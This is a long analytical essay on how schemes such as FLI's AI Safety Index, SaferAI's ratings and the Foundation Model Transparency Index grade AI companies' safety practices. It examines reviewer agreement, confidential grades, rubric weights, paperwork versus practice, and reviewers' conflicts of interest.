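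Two of the models' errors would matter to anyone grading companies. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated confidence by up to 25 percentage points. A publisher could make its results more repeatable by averaging over both orders, but Baig and colleagues did this and the models still performed poorly. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite a rubric in their instructions against doing so. On 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points. A model with a similar bias might reward a safety framework for closely following the wording of a checklist.

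The human preferences are an uncertain standard too. Before the discussions, researchers who scored the same proposals agreed on which was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. The 77% applies to pairs that the researchers chose because someone saw a clear difference. In closer cases, a model that disagrees with one expert may agree with another, and we can't tell which expert is right by counting matches.

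## How much of the reasoning readers can check

When two graders disagree about a company, a reader can choose between them only by looking at what each relied on and how they reasoned. A publisher can make four things available for this:

- The evidence: the documents, quotations or facts that the graders had in front of them.
- The rule: how evidence becomes a score, including any weights.
- The rationale: the written reason for a particular score.
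- The individual scores: what each grader gave before anyone averaged the scores or settled the differences.

| Scheme | Evidence | Rule | Rationale | Individual scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI AI Safety Index | Full grading sheets and survey answers | Grade descriptions and averaging, but no weights within a domain | Selected remarks, without names | Confidential |
| SaferAI ratings | Quotations from each framework | Checklists, scale and weights | A reason for each of 780 scores | Final scores only |
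| Foundation Model Transparency Index | A report on each company's disclosures | A definition for each indicator, one point each | A justification for each score | Rate of agreement only |
| White House commitments study | Evidence for each of 480 scores | 30 indicators of equal weight | The evidence cited for each score | Rate of agreement only |

AI Lab Watch publishes its criteria and weights. It has only one scorer, so its published scores are that scorer's own. None of the schemes with more than one grader publishes each grader's scores.

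In the White House study, Wang and colleagues gave a zero both when the documents they found fell short and when they found no documents. Eleven of the 16 companies got zero on every indicator for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. From the scores alone, a reader cannot tell whether a company has a weak policy or the search missed its policy.

### OpenAI's advisory group in two schemes

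Under OpenAI's safety framework, a Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leaders on risk. SaferAI and the AI Safety Index both assessed this arrangement, probably from the same text, since OpenAI had not updated its framework between the two assessments.

One of SaferAI's criteria is whether a company has a committee that advises management on decisions involving risk. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% on it and supported the score with a quotation and a reason. Readers can also calculate how much this score adds to OpenAI's total. The criterion is one of six equally weighted criteria under advice and challenge, where OpenAI averages 48%. Advice and challenge makes up 20% of risk governance, which makes up 25% of the total, so the 90% adds 0.75 points. A reader who thinks the committee deserves only 50%, because OpenAI's leaders can overrule it, can work out that OpenAI's total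 would fall by a third of a point.

As with Meta, OpenAI's detailed scores differ slightly from the main results, with 39% for risk governance instead of 35%. Readers can find such discrepancies only because the detailed scores are public.

In the AI Safety Index, the reviewers objected that OpenAI permits "leadership to override" the group. The Future of Life Institute's first recommendation to the company is to remove that power. OpenAI got a C+ for Safety Frameworks. Readers have only a summary that quotes three words of the objection, so they do not know how many reviewers shared it, what else those reviewers wrote or how far it lowered anyone's grade.

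The two assessments are compatible, since OpenAI has an advisory committee and the company's leaders can overrule it. Under SaferAI's criterion, the company gets credit for having the committee, whereas the panel's reviewers were free to object that the committee lacks power. That lack of power may well be the more important fact, but nobody outside the panel can see how the panel weighed it in grading.

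The Index is more open than SaferAI in that its sheets cover company conduct as well as frameworks, and an outsider could use them to grade all nine companies again. But the sheets contain the evidence that reviewers received, and a reviewer could have ignored most of it or relied on something they already knew. SaferAI, by contrast, ties each quotation to a particular score.

Some of the Future of Life Institute's findings are hard to check because it no longer publishes exact domain scores. It reports that OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment and Anthropic leads in the other five domains. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a C+ in Risk Assessment, and Anthropic and OpenAI both have a D+ in Existential Safety. The institute presumably used the unrounded scores to determine who leads.

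The published remarks sometimes show that reviewers disagreed. In Governance and Accountability, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. All three companies got an F. If four reviewers graded the domain, one could have given each company a C and the average would still have been an F.

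### Confidential grades

The Index names its seven reviewers but, with good reason, doesn't disclose the grades each of them gave. Most are academics in a small field who may want access to a company's models or jobs there for their students, and they could lose either if they were publicly known to have given the company an F. Confidentiality lets them be candid. It also makes it harder for a company to pressure its harshest grader, and it keeps public debate on what the company did rather than on why a particular professor gave it a D.

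Psychological research partly supports this argument. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews studies of how people judge when they expect to have to justify their judgments. People who know what their audience thinks tend to shift towards its view. A reviewer whose grades were public would know that the company wanted a high grade, and might know that colleagues in AI safety wanted a low one. Publishing reviewers' names could therefore distort grades in either direction.

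The same research also supports asking reviewers to explain their judgments in some form. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, and care more about how people reached a judgment than about the judgment itself. A reviewer who may leave the reasons blank has less incentive to think this carefully. However, people who expect to justify themselves sometimes give more weight to irrelevant information.

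The main argument against keeping individual grades confidential is that an average can hide how much reviewers disagree. Four reviewers who agree that a company is mediocre and each give it a C+ produce a C+. Grades of A, A, D+ and F also produce a C+, since they average 2.33, even though those reviewers are split over whether the company is excellent or terrible and none of them gave it the published grade.

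Readers also cannot spot outlying grades, although one reviewer's grade can change a company's overall letter grade. They also cannot check whether a reviewer with ties to a company graded it generously.

Publishing the grades anonymously would address most of these objections. The publisher could print every grade in a domain under a code, such as Reviewer A, along with that reviewer's full comments. Readers could then see how much the grades varied and whether a reviewer was strict with every company or harsh on only one. The US National Institutes of Health does something similar, giving applicants the assigned reviewers' critiques and scores without names, and a list of everyone on the panel.

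But anonymity is hard to protect on a panel of seven. If only the three or four people with expertise in a domain grade it, a company might guess who wrote a particular comment. Changing each grader's code for each domain would make this harder, but readers could no longer see whether the same person marked a company down in every domain.

Publishing only the highest and lowest grades would protect reviewers better. Readers could see that a panel was split, but not whether one reviewer or several gave the lowest grade. With three reviewers, this would conceal little, because anyone who also had the exact average could work out the third grade. A single agreement statistic for the whole Index, such as Krippendorff's alpha, would not identify any reviewer. Readers couldn't use it to spot an outlier, but they could see whether the panel broadly agreed, and there is little reason not to publish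 at least that.

### Whether published reasons explain the scores

A grader may settle on a score first and then look for reasons to support it. Lerner and Tetlock found that people who learn they must explain a judgment only after committing to it tend to defend it rather than reconsider it. A reviewer who picks a letter grade and then adds an optional comment is in a similar position.

Scorers who use a rubric can also edit their reasons after scoring. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) reports that when its two scorers disagreed, they merged their justifications after agreeing on a score. Readers see one reason for the final score and may not learn that one scorer first argued for the opposite score.

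A reader can still check whether a quoted passage supports a score without knowing when the scorer thought of the argument. This check can show that the score is defensible, but not why the scorer chose it over the next one on the scale. A publisher could test whether the written reasons explain that choice by giving them to new graders without the scores and asking the graders to work out the scores. If the graders often confused a 25% with a 50%, the original scorers must have used something other than the written reasons to choose between the two.

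SaferAI published about 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, which is about 130 words per score or 8,300 per company. Few people will read all of it, but each company has a motive to read its own part. Publishing reasons can also keep scorers careful, even if most readers never look at them.

Stelling and colleagues give a reason for every score but justify the weights only by their own view of each criterion's importance. Within risk governance, decision-making counts for 25%, culture for 10% and transparency for 5%. A reader who thinks transparency matters as much as decision-making has no argument to respond to.

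If SaferAI gave all six headings under risk governance equal weight, Anthropic's total would rise by about one point and OpenAI's would barely change, roughly doubling Anthropic's lead. Readers can do this calculation because SaferAI publishes its weights, though it doesn't defend them. They can't do the same for a domain of the AI Safety Index, which has no fixed weights.

### Companies' right of reply

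The companies are the readers most likely to find mistakes. The Transparency Index has given them a formal chance to do so in every edition.

In 2023, the researchers sent each of ten companies its 100 scores, with the source and justification for each, and gave it two weeks to respond. Companies could cite only information that was public by 15 September 2023. All ten replied, and eight contested a total of 70 scores. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the researchers left most of the contested scores unchanged, and the eight companies gained a net total of 10 points. Many of the challenges rested on misunderstandings of the indicators or the justifications, so the researchers made both clearer.

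Scores moved much further in later editions, mainly because companies could now disclose new information during the process. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes several weeks of emails and video meetings in which companies clarified and added to their submissions. New information, including information in the companies' first submissions, accounted for 14.2 points of the average score. The published reports also note where a company disclosed something useful but not enough to earn the point, so readers can see how the researchers set the threshold for a point.

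In 2025, all 13 companies received their scores and justifications, even those that had refused to submit a report. They corrected, clarified or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators. The average score rose by 9.7 points as a result, almost a quarter of the final average, and Wan and colleagues report that AI21 Labs gained 19 points. A few of the changes came from the researchers' efforts to score companies consistently.

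The 2023 figure is the best guide to how many errors a right of reply corrects, because companies could not add new information. It suggests that the original scores were mostly sound, or at least that companies could not show otherwise. But companies have no reason to contest points they didn't deserve, so the process corrects scores that are too low and leaves most of those that are too high uncorrected. Inviting outside researchers to challenge scores as well would reduce this bias.

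The 2023 correspondence was also private. Readers can see the final scores and justifications, but not what the companies argued or which arguments failed.

Neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute describes a similar stage in its published method. A company can still write a detailed rebuttal to SaferAI, which gives a quotation and a reason for every score. The Institute's AI Safety Index gives companies less to respond to. A company can supply facts through the survey before the reviewers grade it, but afterwards it can only dispute an entry in the evidence sheets or object that its grade seems unfair. The Institute could send each company its own entries before the reviewers see them, which would catch factual errors without exposing any reviewer's grade.

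## Whether the grade measures safety practice or paperwork

Sending companies their own entries would catch factual errors, but even correct entries may describe little except what a company has written about itself. A grade is valid if it measures what its publisher says it measures. For example, SaferAI set out to score only Anthropic's published framework, and its 34% is a reasonable measure of that. The score would mislead a reader who took it as a measure of how safely Anthropic behaves.

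### From a written promise to a lower risk

A company can have the right statements in its safety documents without reducing risk in practice. Suppose it promises to test every model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, and to hold back any model that scores above a set threshold. The company might skip the test, set the threshold so high that no model reaches it, or release a model that exceeds it. Even if the company keeps its promise, attackers might use the model in a way that the test doesn't cover. A scorer who reads only the promise can't rule out any of these problems.

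xAI provides a real example. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing the results of its evaluations. A draft of the framework had included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations exceeded them. The final version, which xAI published the following month, no longer contained those thresholds. Someone scoring the final version alone would notice that it lacked thresholds, but not that a model had already passed the old ones.

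Documents can still affect practice. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who worked with METR in 2023 to develop such safety policies, calls them "forcing functions". If a company's policy says that training a more capable model is unsafe without certain safeguards, the company has a reason to build them in time. Employees and regulators can also hold a company to a published promise. A good framework is therefore some evidence of good practice.

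### Two imaginary companies

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, are each scored out of 100 for their documents and again for their practice. Alder gets 80 for documents and 20 for practice, while Birch gets 20 for documents and 80 for practice. If practice is what keeps people safe, Birch should rank first.

A rubric that covers only the framework gives Alder 80 and Birch 20. A panel's result depends on how much evidence about practice its reviewers receive and how much weight they give it:

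score = (1 − w) × documents + w × practice

By a rough count, eight of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators rest mainly on evidence from outside the company. These are the four safety benchmarks, serious incidents, military use, the whistleblowing track record and lobbying. If a reviewer weighted the indicators evenly within each domain, these eight would make up about 17% of the overall score.

| Method | Weight on practice (w) | Alder | Birch |
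|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric that covers only the framework | 0% | 80 | 20 |
| Panel that weights the Index's indicators evenly | 17% | 70 | 30 |
| Panel that bases half its grade on outside evidence | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Auditor with inside access | 80% | 32 | 68 |

The panel narrows the gap but still ranks the wrong company first unless it bases more than half of its grade on evidence about practice. Real reviewers may well give outside evidence more than 17% of the weight, as they apparently did when they failed xAI on Current Harms. The other 29 indicators also partly reflect practice, since a company's report of a test it ran is usually true. But the Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful, which Alder could exploit.

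Few real companies are likely to be as lopsided as Alder or Birch, because a company that takes safety seriously will probably write about it seriously too. The Index's own grades allow a rough check, since the Safety Frameworks domain mostly concerns documents and the Current Harms domain mostly concerns how models and companies have behaved. The Summer 2026 grades in these two domains correlate at 0.70 across all nine companies, but at only 0.12 among the six below the top three. Meta got a C- for its framework and a D- for current harms, while Alibaba Cloud, which has no framework, got a D- and a C-.

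Six companies are too few to prove much, and some of the same reviewers may have graded both domains. Still, in these figures the quality of a company's documents seems to help distinguish the leaders from the other companies, but seems a poor guide to differences among the others.

### How rubrics reward form

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria test whether a framework describes a required process, not whether the process is any good. A company can earn credit for promising an outside audit and then choose an auditor who lacks expertise or independence. To judge quality, scorers would need internal documents and data on whether safeguards work.

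They also defend the approach by saying that they chose practices they believe companies should document publicly, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This defends low scores better than high ones. A company with a low score has either poor practice or poor disclosure, and the public has reason to object to both. A company with a high score might, like Alder, have good documentation but poor practice.

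In the White House study, companies with nothing to watermark still earned full marks for watermarking, an extreme case of form without substance. Wang and colleagues divided that commitment into four indicators, which together make up 13.3 points of a company's total. Anthropic made no audio or image models but earned all four. Had the researchers excluded them as not applicable, Anthropic would have met 20 of the remaining 26 indicators, and its overall score would have fallen from 80% to 76.9%. Its lead over Google, which does make such models and scored 76.7%, would have almost disappeared. Palantir would have dropped from 37% to 27%.

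The eight companies that do make audio or image models averaged 83.9% on watermarking, still higher than the average for any other commitment, so the industry's good result was partly real.

Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children even though its encryption prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, because the White House had not defined what protecting children required. The encryption arguably also advances privacy, which is another of the commitments. A scorer with a yes-or-no indicator for each commitment can give both points but cannot record that progress on one has set back the other. Wang and colleagues question whether such broad commitments are meaningful.

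Stricter wording can prevent some of this. All 16 companies earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. But Wang and colleagues did not treat membership as proof that companies shared information about risks there, and only seven earned the separate point for doing so.

Their rule on evidence was more limiting. They counted only what companies had published themselves, and excluded news reports, leaks and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because companies could control their own scores by deciding what to publish, but that control also makes the scores a weaker measure of what companies do in practice.

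### Writing for the checklist

Once a company knows the criteria, it can raise its score by changing either its practice or its documents, and changing documents is much easier. A typical company could move most of the way to SaferAI's peer ceiling by copying text, without running any extra tests. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public grading may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for reputation.

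G42's third place in SaferAI's study could be an example of a grade that measures paperwork, since SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The help may have given G42 a better plan for managing risk or just a document that uses SaferAI's concepts, and the total score isn't enough to tell which. If the help raised the score without improving the plan, its effect was limited, because G42 scored 24%, still 10 points below Anthropic.

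California's fines for violating a framework somewhat discourage empty promises, but they are small for most of these companies and could also lead them to weaken their commitments. A cautious lawyer might change "we will pause" to "we may consider pausing", which protects the company but loses marks under SaferAI's rule on discretionary language.

A company would find it harder to tailor its paperwork to a panel than to a fixed rubric, because it can't know which indicators the reviewers will emphasise. But five of the Index's ten Information Sharing indicators concern reporting to the G7, signing the EU's code of practice, joining the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, answering FLI's survey and endorsing a statement on superintelligence. A company can do most of these without changing how it builds models.

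Signing commitments also seems to have helped in the Safety Frameworks domain. The Future of Life Institute reports that the four companies without a framework gained marks there only for having signed relevant commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference". It also says that reviewers raised Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's grades slightly for having dedicated safety teams. The credit was small, since none of the four got more than a D-. But one of them, Mistral, had signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise to publish a framework.

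### What the panel saw beyond the documents

In 2026, FLI's reviewers judged xAI's risk thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connected a breach to a decision about releasing the model. They could have found this gap by reading the framework carefully, without evidence of what xAI does in practice, and a rubric can catch it too.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a table of SaferAI's rubric scores that the 2025 reviewers received, already listed xAI at 10% for its protocol on whether to go ahead with a model. But a rubric can dilute such a finding by averaging it with higher scores. xAI got 75% for naming a person responsible for each risk, three times Anthropic's score, and 75% for its procedures for escalating incidents. As a result, it averaged 40% on decision-making, close to Anthropic's 44%. The 2026 panel concluded that xAI had no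 defined decision-making authority. xAI published a new framework between the two assessments, so some of the difference may come from changes in its text.

The panel looked further beyond company documents when it assessed lobbying and whistleblowing. Reviewers noted that OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 and reversed its position on an Illinois bill within a month. They contrasted the public statements of Google DeepMind's chief executive with Google's conduct, and called Google "largely uncooperative on policy". They found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what someone may say about it, and for other cases of suppressing dissent.

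None of this required a panel. FLI's staff collected the evidence from news reports and public records, and someone with a fixed rubric could score the same facts. AI Lab Watch also grades conduct, using fixed weights. The AI Safety Index reflects more of what developers do beyond their paperwork than SaferAI's ratings do, mainly because its publisher gathers a wider range of evidence.

An expert panel has an advantage over a fixed rubric when one fact changes how much another should count. Suppose a company's whistleblowing policy deserves 70 out of 100 and its record of following the policy deserves 10. A rubric that averages the two gives 40. But a policy protects employees only as far as the company honours it, so multiplying the scores as percentages gives a more realistic 7. Reviewers can make this kind of adjustment without a rule, while a rubric can make it only if its author foresaw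 the problem.

Much of the panel's evidence still came from the companies. The Risk Assessment domain is supposed to cover tests that companies have carried out, but reviewers learn about most of them from system cards and survey answers. Some answers do reveal what companies do in practice. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, and the report criticises it for leaving that period largely unassessed. No other company explained when outside testing took place relative to internal use, so OpenAI's competitors may do the same or worse without disclosing it.

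The Future of Life Institute concedes that the Index may undervalue safety culture and cannot assess, for example, how much a company spends on protecting its models from theft. In the previous edition, the institute reported that reviewers saw a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their actual practice. The reviewers had little information on the size of that gap at any particular company.

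### Anthropic's loosened pause commitment

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework tests both methods. Anthropic had worded its original promise to pause rather softly. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

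Version 3.0 replaced this with a more flexible approach that includes a roadmap for safety work, regular risk reports, outside review of some reports, and an appendix of Anthropic's commitments that depend on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute describes the change as a retreat from a unilateral pause to "consideration" of one, depending on competitors.

Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 34% for version 2.2, from May 2025, and did not score version 3.0. The published weights allow an estimate of how much the change could matter. In the 2025 table, Anthropic got 75% for its protocol on whether to go ahead with a model, a criterion worth about 1.6% of the total. If a scorer cut that mark to 10%, Anthropic's total would fall by one point, about the size of its lead over OpenAI.

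Scores on other criteria could rise. Anthropic scored only 26% on risk identification, and its new risk reports might raise that because they must discuss how its models could pose threats. A 10-point gain there would add 2.5 points to the total. SaferAI's method could therefore give a higher total to a policy that had dropped its best-known promise, although a reader could see which criterion had fallen.

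A panel free to set its own weights might have treated the lost promise as decisive. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board", and FLI's first recommendation to the company was to reverse it. Yet Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks went up. The grades of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had also retreated from their pledges, show no consistent penalty either:

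| Company | Safety Frameworks, Winter 2025 | Safety Frameworks, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |

OpenAI's steady grade is unsurprising, because both panels assessed the same version of its framework. Anthropic's grade may have risen because the 2026 reviewers had more to read, including a separate compliance framework that Anthropic first published in December 2025. They praised the detail of its definitions, thresholds and risk tiers, along with its outside reviews and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a role that had existed since the first version. The change in the panel's membership may also have affected the grade. The rise could be as small as 0.01 grade points, because FLI appears to round down.

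The harshest remark may also have come from a reviewer whose colleagues were more impressed by the detail. Outsiders can't tell, because individual grades are confidential. The panel did comment on the loss of the promise, but a reader who looked only at the letter grade would conclude that Anthropic's framework had improved.

Whether the grade should have fallen depends on whether the old promise actually constrained Anthropic. Many people believed it did. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. If it did, dropping the promise removed a real constraint, and a valid safety grade should have fallen.

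The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, raises the possibility that Anthropic was already releasing models whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. If so, the rewrite changed the document more than the practice, and both the 34% and the earlier C+ gave credit for a constraint that did not exist. The post also criticises the loss of firm commitments, but argues that breaking them openly shows more integrity than breaking them silently later. Under a rubric that rewards firm language, however, a company gets more marks for a promise it won't keep than for honestly saying it isn't making one.

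Outsiders can test a company's promise to pause only when the company reaches the point where it must pause. Before then, they can examine the reasoning in its risk reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* does this for part of Anthropic's February 2026 report. METR questioned the report's use of survey evidence, because METR's own research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to similar questions. It also argued that the report missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. Anthropic can earn credit on SaferAI's checklist for publishing a risk report and arranging an outside review, but only a review like METR's tests whether the report's argument is sound. A panellist grading nine companies is unlikely to have time for such a review.

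Company practice can also change faster than either method can track. The panel read version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, but by 8 July the company was on version 3.4. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. The Index has an indicator for outside testing before release, so the next panel could consider that refusal. A rubric that covers only frameworks would miss it unless Anthropic also changed its framework's text.

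### How examiners rate bank management

Bank supervisors in the United States have long faced a similar choice between measurable facts and judgment. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They can rely heavily on financial ratios for most of these, but to rate management they have to judge how well the board and executives understand and control the bank's risks. The regulators' policy is to give management special consideration in the overall rating, which is not an average of the six.

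Defenders of the management rating argue that ratios mostly describe the past, so a bank can look healthy while its managers take risks that will cause losses later. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 gives this argument some support. Examiners had lowered their rating of its management to "fair" in the summer of 2022, but they underestimated the danger. They still rated its liquidity as satisfactory, and the bank collapsed when depositors withdrew their money faster than it could pay.

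Critics call bank ratings subjective, and there is evidence that a bank's rating depends on who examines it. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used this rotation to compare the two groups of examiners and found that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners. Because the schedule was set in advance, differences between the banks are unlikely to explain the gap.

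Reforms in 2025 favoured the critics. In October, two federal regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed to focus formal criticism of banks on matters that could materially harm their finances. In November, the Federal Reserve changed its separate ratings for large bank holding companies, which cover capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Previously, a deficient rating in any of the three prevented a company from counting as "well managed", a status that gives it more freedom to expand. Now a company can keep that status with one deficient rating, provided it is the milder of the two deficient grades. A company is therefore less likely to lose the status because of poor governance alone.

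Bank examiners also have two advantages over anyone grading AI companies from outside. They can read internal records and question staff, so they judge management on much more than published documents. And enough banks have failed for researchers to check whether poor ratings came before the failures. The AI Safety Index's reviewers have neither advantage, so even a strong defence of examiners' judgment would not show that the panel's is equally well informed.

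## How reviewers' opinions of a company affect its grade

Reviewers who can't inspect a company's internal records have to decide how far to believe what it publishes, and most of them already have an opinion of the company when they start. That opinion can affect a grade in four ways:

- Relevant knowledge: the reviewer knows something about the company's past conduct that bears on the matter at hand. Mistral, for instance, promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework and still hasn't, which is a reason to doubt its next promise.
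- Halo effect: an overall impression changes marks on matters it has nothing to do with, as when a reviewer who admires a company's research is generous about its whistleblowing policy.
- Hostility or loyalty: the reviewer wants the company to do badly or well.
- Conflict of interest: the reviewer has a stake in how the company fares, such as a job, a fee or a legal dispute. A conflict may not change the grade at all, but readers have no way of knowing whether it did.

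A reviewer's opinion of a company makes its grade more accurate only when the opinion rests on relevant knowledge. That knowledge is hard to separate from other influences, because the same event can give a reviewer both useful information and a grudge.

### When a difference in trust should count

Suppose a company pledges to hold back any model that fails a safety test. Two reviewers agree that its policy deserves a B (3.0 grade points) if the company will keep the pledge and a D (1.0) if it won't. They disagree only about the company. One puts the chance that it keeps its word at 90%, and the other at 50%. Their expected grades are

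0.9 × 3.0 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 2.8

0.5 × 3.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 2.0

The same text therefore gets roughly a B- from one reviewer and a C from the other.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change each reviewer's trust:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the company keeps its word ÷ chance if it doesn't)

Suppose the company has also promised to publish its test results by certain dates, and that companies that keep their word meet such deadlines 90% of the time, while those that don't keep their word meet them 30% of the time. Each deadline met then triples the odds that the company keeps its word, and each one missed divides those odds by 7.

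| What both reviewers learn | First reviewer's trust | Second reviewer's trust | Gap between their grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| The company met one deadline | 96% | 75% | 0.43 |
| It met three deadlines | 99.6% | 96% | 0.06 |
| It missed one deadline | 56% | 13% | 0.88 |
| It missed three deadlines | 3% | 0.3% | 0.05 |

A single missed deadline pushes the two grades slightly further apart, but a longer record of either meeting or missing deadlines brings them together. Prior opinions therefore matter most when there is little record, as with a new company or a promise to pause, which outsiders can rarely test.

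The difference in trust should affect the grade if it comes from facts that the other reviewer could check. If the second reviewer doubts the company because it broke an earlier promise that the first has never heard of, the first would probably lower their grade on finding out. Averaging the two grades to 2.4 only partly corrects for the first reviewer's ignorance. Adding the broken promise to the evidence sheet, where all reviewers can see it, would be better.

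Reviewers can count the same evidence twice. A reviewer who starts with 90% trust in a company and hears about one missed deadline should drop to 56%. If the same missed deadline later appears in the evidence sheet and the reviewer treats it as new evidence, trust falls to 16% and the grade falls from 2.1 to 1.3. Well-informed reviewers are most at risk of this error because they have already heard about much of what is in the sheets.

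SaferAI's method avoids the problem by taking every framework at face value, which amounts to trusting every company 100%. In the example, every reviewer would give the policy a B. This treats companies alike, but it ignores their track records, so it is too generous to companies that have broken promises.

### Views and interests on the FLI panel

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says it chose its seven reviewers for their expertise and their "absence of conflicts of interest". It doesn't define a conflict of interest, but it acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments.

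Several reviewers have strong public views on AI risk. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, initiated the Center for AI Safety's well-known statement on the subject. Sneha Revanur founded and leads Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Excluding everyone with such views would leave few experts to choose from. These views also barely affect the ranking, because a reviewer who thinks that all frontier development is reckless will be strict with all nine companies. An opinion about one company is a bigger problem because it can shift that company's grade relative to the others.

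Two of the seven reviewers have connections to legal disputes involving OpenAI. One is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who testified as an expert witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk alleged that they had betrayed promises to keep the company a nonprofit. OpenAI (2025) responded with counterclaims, alleging that its other founders had refused Musk's demands for control in 2017 and 2018. Russell's rate was $5,000 an hour, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that he testified on 4 May and was Musk's only expert witness on AI technology. FLI sent out its grading sheets 30 days after he testified.

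Musk also owns xAI, which the Index grades, so Russell had recently done paid work for the owner of one graded company in a lawsuit against another. Russell's biography in the Index doesn't mention this work.

Russell's testimony was fairly general. He listed dangers of AI and warned that a "winner-take-all" struggle over its future threatens humanity, a criticism that applies to xAI as much as to OpenAI. A jury later threw out Musk's lawsuit, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*.

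The other connection is through Encode. In August 2025, OpenAI served one subpoena (a legal demand for documents or testimony) on Encode and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's case with Musk, not a lawsuit against Encode. OpenAI wanted to know about Encode's funders and any contact with Musk. According to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, it also asked for all documents about SB 53, the California safety law that Encode had helped to draft and OpenAI had opposed.

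In The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Calvin calls the subpoenas an attempt to intimidate critics and says that Musk doesn't fund Encode and has never spoken to its staff. TheZvi's *OpenAI #15* quotes his account of a sheriff's deputy knocking on the door with a subpoena at dinner time. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied the accusation and said the subpoenas concerned evidence for the Musk case. In *Silicon Valley scares AI security advocates*, Kwon says that several groups opposed OpenAI's restructuring after Musk sued, and that this raised questions about who funded them and whether they were coordinating. The same article reports that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's suit. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that an OpenAI lawyer described the effort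 as a way to expose conflicts of interest.

NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits, including Encode, had received subpoenas after criticising OpenAI. FLI was also among them, so the publisher of the Index has been in conflict with a company it grades.

Revanur's position shows how hard it is to separate a reviewer's knowledge of a company from hostility towards it. The subpoenas are arguably evidence of how OpenAI treats its critics, which is relevant to its governance, and Revanur, as Encode's president, knows more about them than most reviewers do. But anyone whose small organisation has had to find lawyers to answer OpenAI might also resent the company. Reviewers also criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, and a reviewer whose organisation helped to write that law could hardly be neutral on that point.

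The published results show no obvious effect of reviewers' opinions of a company on its grade. OpenAI came second with almost the same score as in the previous edition, and the score of Elon Musk's xAI fell sharply, so the panel as a whole can't have favoured Musk. But the averages could still hide one unusually harsh or generous reviewer.

It is easier to estimate how much harm one hostile reviewer could do. If four reviewers grade each domain and one of them marks a company *d* grade points below the others in *m* of the six domains, the company's overall score falls by

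(m × d) / (4 × 6)

Anthropic finished 0.38 ahead of OpenAI. A single reviewer would have had to mark OpenAI about 1.5 points too low in every domain to keep it out of first place. That is very unlikely, particularly because FLI assigns reviewers only to domains that match their expertise. One reviewer could far more easily have kept OpenAI from getting a C+, since marking it half a point too low in one domain would have been enough.

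### Uneven attention to military work

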